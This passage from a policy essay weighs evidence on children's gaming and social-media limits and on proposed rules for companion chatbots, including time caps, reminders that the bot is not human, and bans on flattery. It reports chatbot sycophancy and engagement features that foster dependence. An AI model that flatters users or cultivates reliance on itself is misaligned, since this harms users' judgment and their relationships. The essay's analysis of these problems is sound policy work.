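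These figures understate the total effect of China's limits because the 2019 rule already applied at the time of the first survey. Underreporting may bias them in the other direction, since a 16-year-old may not admit to playing illegally. Total time online is a more reliable measure because children had less reason to lie about it. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts to get around the limits. Even so, enough children complied to bring average use down substantially.

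Less time spent gaming did not bring the benefits the government wanted. Wang found no detectable improvement in grades, no clear increase in studying, no clear gain in physical health, and some signs of worse mental well-being. Exam results for 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou also showed no robust effect. These results show that a law can cut gaming hours without making the average child better off, though they cover a short period, and children whose gaming was never a problem had little to gain from stopping.

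Two other studies of Chinese children reported more success, on weaker evidence. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils with an average age of almost 11. Of these, 93.6% reported complying with the 2021 rule, and average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the rule normally allows only three hours of online play. The researchers acknowledge that some of the time may have gone on offline games, which the rule does not cover. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, had criticised the team's earlier report for leaving out the 2019 limits, because readers could think the 2021 rule introduced limits when it tightened existing ones.

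Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, tracked 459 rural adolescents' scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire for a year from September 2021. Among the 151 who began above the questionnaire's cut-off, the average score fell from 41 to 30 on a scale from 10 to 60, which is below the cut-off. Much of this drop may be a statistical effect, because people selected for high scores tend to score closer to the average next time. The average across all 459 adolescents fell only from about 27 to 24, and the study had no comparison group unaffected by the rule. The 151 with high initial scores had also been playing smartphone games for only three and a half hours a week.

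### From games to chatbots

Time limits on chatbots will probably have less effect than China's limits on games. Adam's Law will by default allow a child two hours a day with each company's companion chatbots, or 14 hours a week, while China allows three hours a week of games. OpenAI says the average teenager uses ChatGPT for far less than two hours a day, so the cap would mainly affect the heaviest users, whom South Korea's ban failed to restrain.

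Games also depend more on other people than chatbots do. Popular Chinese games are team games, and the 2021 rule limited minors to the same hour, so a child who got around the limit at midnight would find few friends to play with. A companion chatbot is just as available to a child who evades a limit alone. However, chatbot companies can enforce limits in much the same way as game companies, because most chatbots run on the company's servers and can stop replying at a set time. American chatbot companies have difficulty identifying which users are children, because they have no equivalent of China's identity registration.

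### Australia's age limit

Australia's law makes platforms responsible for keeping under-16s from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the law by following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. The first report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), covers the first three months.

The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% just before the limit took effect to 42.1% in March and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported the clearest falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. But 81.5% of the 803 children in the follow-up had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

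The law restricts accounts, and a child can watch many videos without one, so not all of that use was evasion. The two percentages imply that roughly four in ten children used the platforms without an account of their own, though some presumably borrowed a parent's. Even if the number of users did not fall, the limit may have helped those who watched logged out, because a platform has less of their history to adapt to and cannot send them notifications without an account.

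MLex's *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (2026) reports that most children who already had accounts kept or replaced them, mainly because platforms' age checks were weak. In a commercial survey covered in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31% of children had ever faced a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Better scanning software would fix only part of the problem, because most children were never scanned. The survey also found that children were moving to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids.

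Children who left social media might also have moved to chatbots, but Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's chatbot use. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that a ban would push lonely children towards AI companions, though so few children had stopped using social media that a large shift was unlikely.

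Internet Retailing points out that the regulator did not design this first report to judge the policy's long-term effectiveness. A lasting effect on well-being could show up only in later surveys, and it would be hard to attribute to the law because every Australian child became subject to it on the same day. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, as Wang compared people on either side of 18, would help isolate the law's effect.

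### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

New York's three-hourly notices are meant to make people less likely to become dependent on a chatbot by reminding them that it is not human. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study technology and health, doubt that this works, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). They argue that users already know their companion chatbots are not human, and that many confide in them because a machine will not judge them. A reminder could therefore encourage more confiding and a stronger bond. It could also make a lonely person feel worse by pointing out that no human is there. In extreme cases, the researchers warn, it might add to suicidal thoughts, since some users believe they could join their companion in another reality or an afterlife.

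The bonds people formed with Woebot support the first part of this argument. Fraser and colleagues add that users can know a chatbot is artificial and still choose to treat it as human while they talk, as people do with fictional characters. The claim that reminders cause harm is less certain. It is a reasonable prediction about vulnerable people, but it needs to be tested in a trial where some users get the reminders and others do not.

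Fraser and colleagues would keep the notices because they cost little and may help some users. That reasoning is sensible for a notice at the start of a conversation, which also protects people who don't know they are talking to an AI. It is less convincing as a reason to repeat the notice every three hours to someone who has used the same companion for a year.

Break reminders interrupt long sessions and prompt the user to do something else, but they miss dependent users whose sessions are frequent but short.

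A company could compare these messages by randomly assigning users to receive no repeated notice, a statement that the chatbot is an AI, a suggestion to take a break, or a suggestion to contact a friend they have mentioned. It would need to ask them over several months how lonely they were and how they coped when the service was down. The suggestion to contact a friend comes closest to Campos-Castillo's recommendation to use chatbots as a bridge to human support.

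### Removing features

A design change is easier to test than a national law because a company can remove a feature for some users and leave it for others. The chatbot trials of farewells, friendliness and flattery described earlier used a similar approach.

These trials are stronger evidence for laws like New York's, which bans flattery and simulated relationships for minors, than any gaming study is for a time limit. The effects were small, so the benefits of such laws would probably be modest. All the participants were adults, and none of the trials tested how companies would respond to a legal ban. They might replace a banned feature with a permitted one that works equally well.

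For feeds, Meta's documents linked fewer notifications to less use. Letting users choose a different design may achieve less than changing it for everyone. Ambrose (2026), an analyst at ITIF, reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that Meta let Facebook and Instagram users switch to feeds in date order in 2023, and that many preferred the personalised version. Ambrose takes this as evidence that complaints about algorithms have no merit. But Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that people can prefer a feed each time they open it and still regret the hours they spend on it.

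A ban on a feature also works only if companies comply with it. Zendle and colleagues cite research that found widespread non-compliance with Belgium's requirement to remove gambling-like loot boxes from games. Flattery by a chatbot is harder to check for than loot boxes in a game, because an inspector would have to sample private conversations or test the chatbot with invented users, who may not behave like real ones.

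### What companies have done themselves

Chatbot companies have introduced safeguards faster than legislatures have. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the times of day the account is active, and gives users it classifies as minors a more restricted version. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie. ChatGPT's parental controls can alert parents when a child seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI also moves users who show severe distress to less emotive models, and its written rules tell ChatGPT to respect people's real-world relationships. Meta lets teenagers talk to its AI characters only if a parent approves.

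Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's approach the most advanced attempt to deal with unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots, because it responds to how a person uses the chatbot, not only to forbidden content. They point out that nobody outside the company can enforce these measures or see how consistently they work.

OpenAI has published figures on undesirable replies and on teenagers' average use, but these do not compare people who had a safeguard with similar people who did not, so they cannot show whether its safeguards reduce dependence. Common Sense Media's criticism of ChatGPT's version for teenagers does not measure the effect on users either.

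OpenAI could produce better evidence with the system it already uses to detect signs of emotional attachment. It could introduce a safeguard for a random half of adult users and publish the share flagged in each half over the following months. The difference would show whether the safeguard helped. The detector's false alarms would matter less because they would affect both halves about equally, though they would still make a real improvement look smaller in percentage terms. The company would also have to check that users had not just learned to stop mentioning their attachment.

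Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the child cannot get round them. Yang and colleagues found that 45% of the rural adolescents in their high-scoring group had no smartphone of their own. Many presumably played on relatives' phones, and the researchers suspect that some grandparents handed theirs over without restriction. A setting that only a parent can switch on gives little protection to a child whose parents are absent, overworked or dependent on the same app. Adam's Law partly addresses this problem by making the restrictive settings the default.

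### Are rules from social media the wrong model?

Ambrose argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. ITIF says age checks expose every adult's identity, time caps override parents' decisions, and users ignore warning labels. It also says vague duties of care lead companies to remove helpful material on subjects such as mental health to avoid lawsuits. ITIF instead recommends device signals that tell apps a user is a child, better parental controls, mandatory protocols for suicidal users, and research funding.

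The record on gaming and social media supports some of this. South Korea's ban did not reduce addiction, and most Australian children with accounts kept them. But Ambrose also argues that time limits fail because children open several accounts or use their parents', and the same workarounds would defeat the parental time limits that ITIF recommends. In China, minors' time online fell by about a fifth even though many of them borrowed accounts, which suggests that evasion weakens a strict limit but does not make it useless. China's limit required every player, including adults, to register their identity, which ITIF opposes. A government that wants a strict age-based limit to work may have to require the same.

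Ambrose's defence of sycophancy is weaker. Ambrose argues against restricting flattery because people enjoy it, citing research that users prefer flattering chatbots even when the advice is bad. But enjoyment isn't the only thing at stake. The research appears to be by Cheng and colleagues, who also found that flattery made people less willing to repair their relationships. ITIF makes a better point, that "sycophancy" is hard to define and some users would call ordinary politeness sycophantic.

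Fraser and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from similar doubts about blocking. They accept age limits and content filters as necessary, but argue that dependence builds up over many private conversations in which no single message breaks a rule. A chatbot company earns money from a user's reliance, while the user's family and the health service bear much of the cost, as with a factory that pollutes a river. They also reject the idea that only children or people with a diagnosis are vulnerable, since a bereavement or a move to a new city can make anyone so. Hence their proposal for a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, on top of specific rules. (One of the three, Raffaele Ciriello, holds an honorary advisory role with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which the paper discloses.)

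This is a better description of how dependence develops than a list of banned phrases or a two-hour cap. However, the failure of blocks is not evidence that a duty of care would succeed. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that Britain set out to create a broad duty for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, because companies and legislators wanted to know what the duty required. A company could also meet a broad duty mostly with paperwork. ITIF's objection that companies would respond by cutting off useful conversations is also serious, since a lonely person might lose a source of comfort and gain nothing in its place.

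The two sides disagree most about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though it noted a growing body of research linking chatbot use to such harm. ITIF would wait for more research while parents manage the risk. Fraser and colleagues want to act before companion chatbots become as entrenched as social media, because changing them then would be harder and would hurt more people.

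A law passed before there is strong evidence for it can still be evaluated afterward. Once Adam's Law takes effect, researchers could compare Californians just under 18 with those just over it, as Wang did in China, or 17-year-olds in California with those in a state without a cap. They would need companies' records of use, as well as surveys that ask about distress during outages and failed attempts to stop. Adam's Law gives researchers no right to the companies' records, so for now they would have to ask for them.
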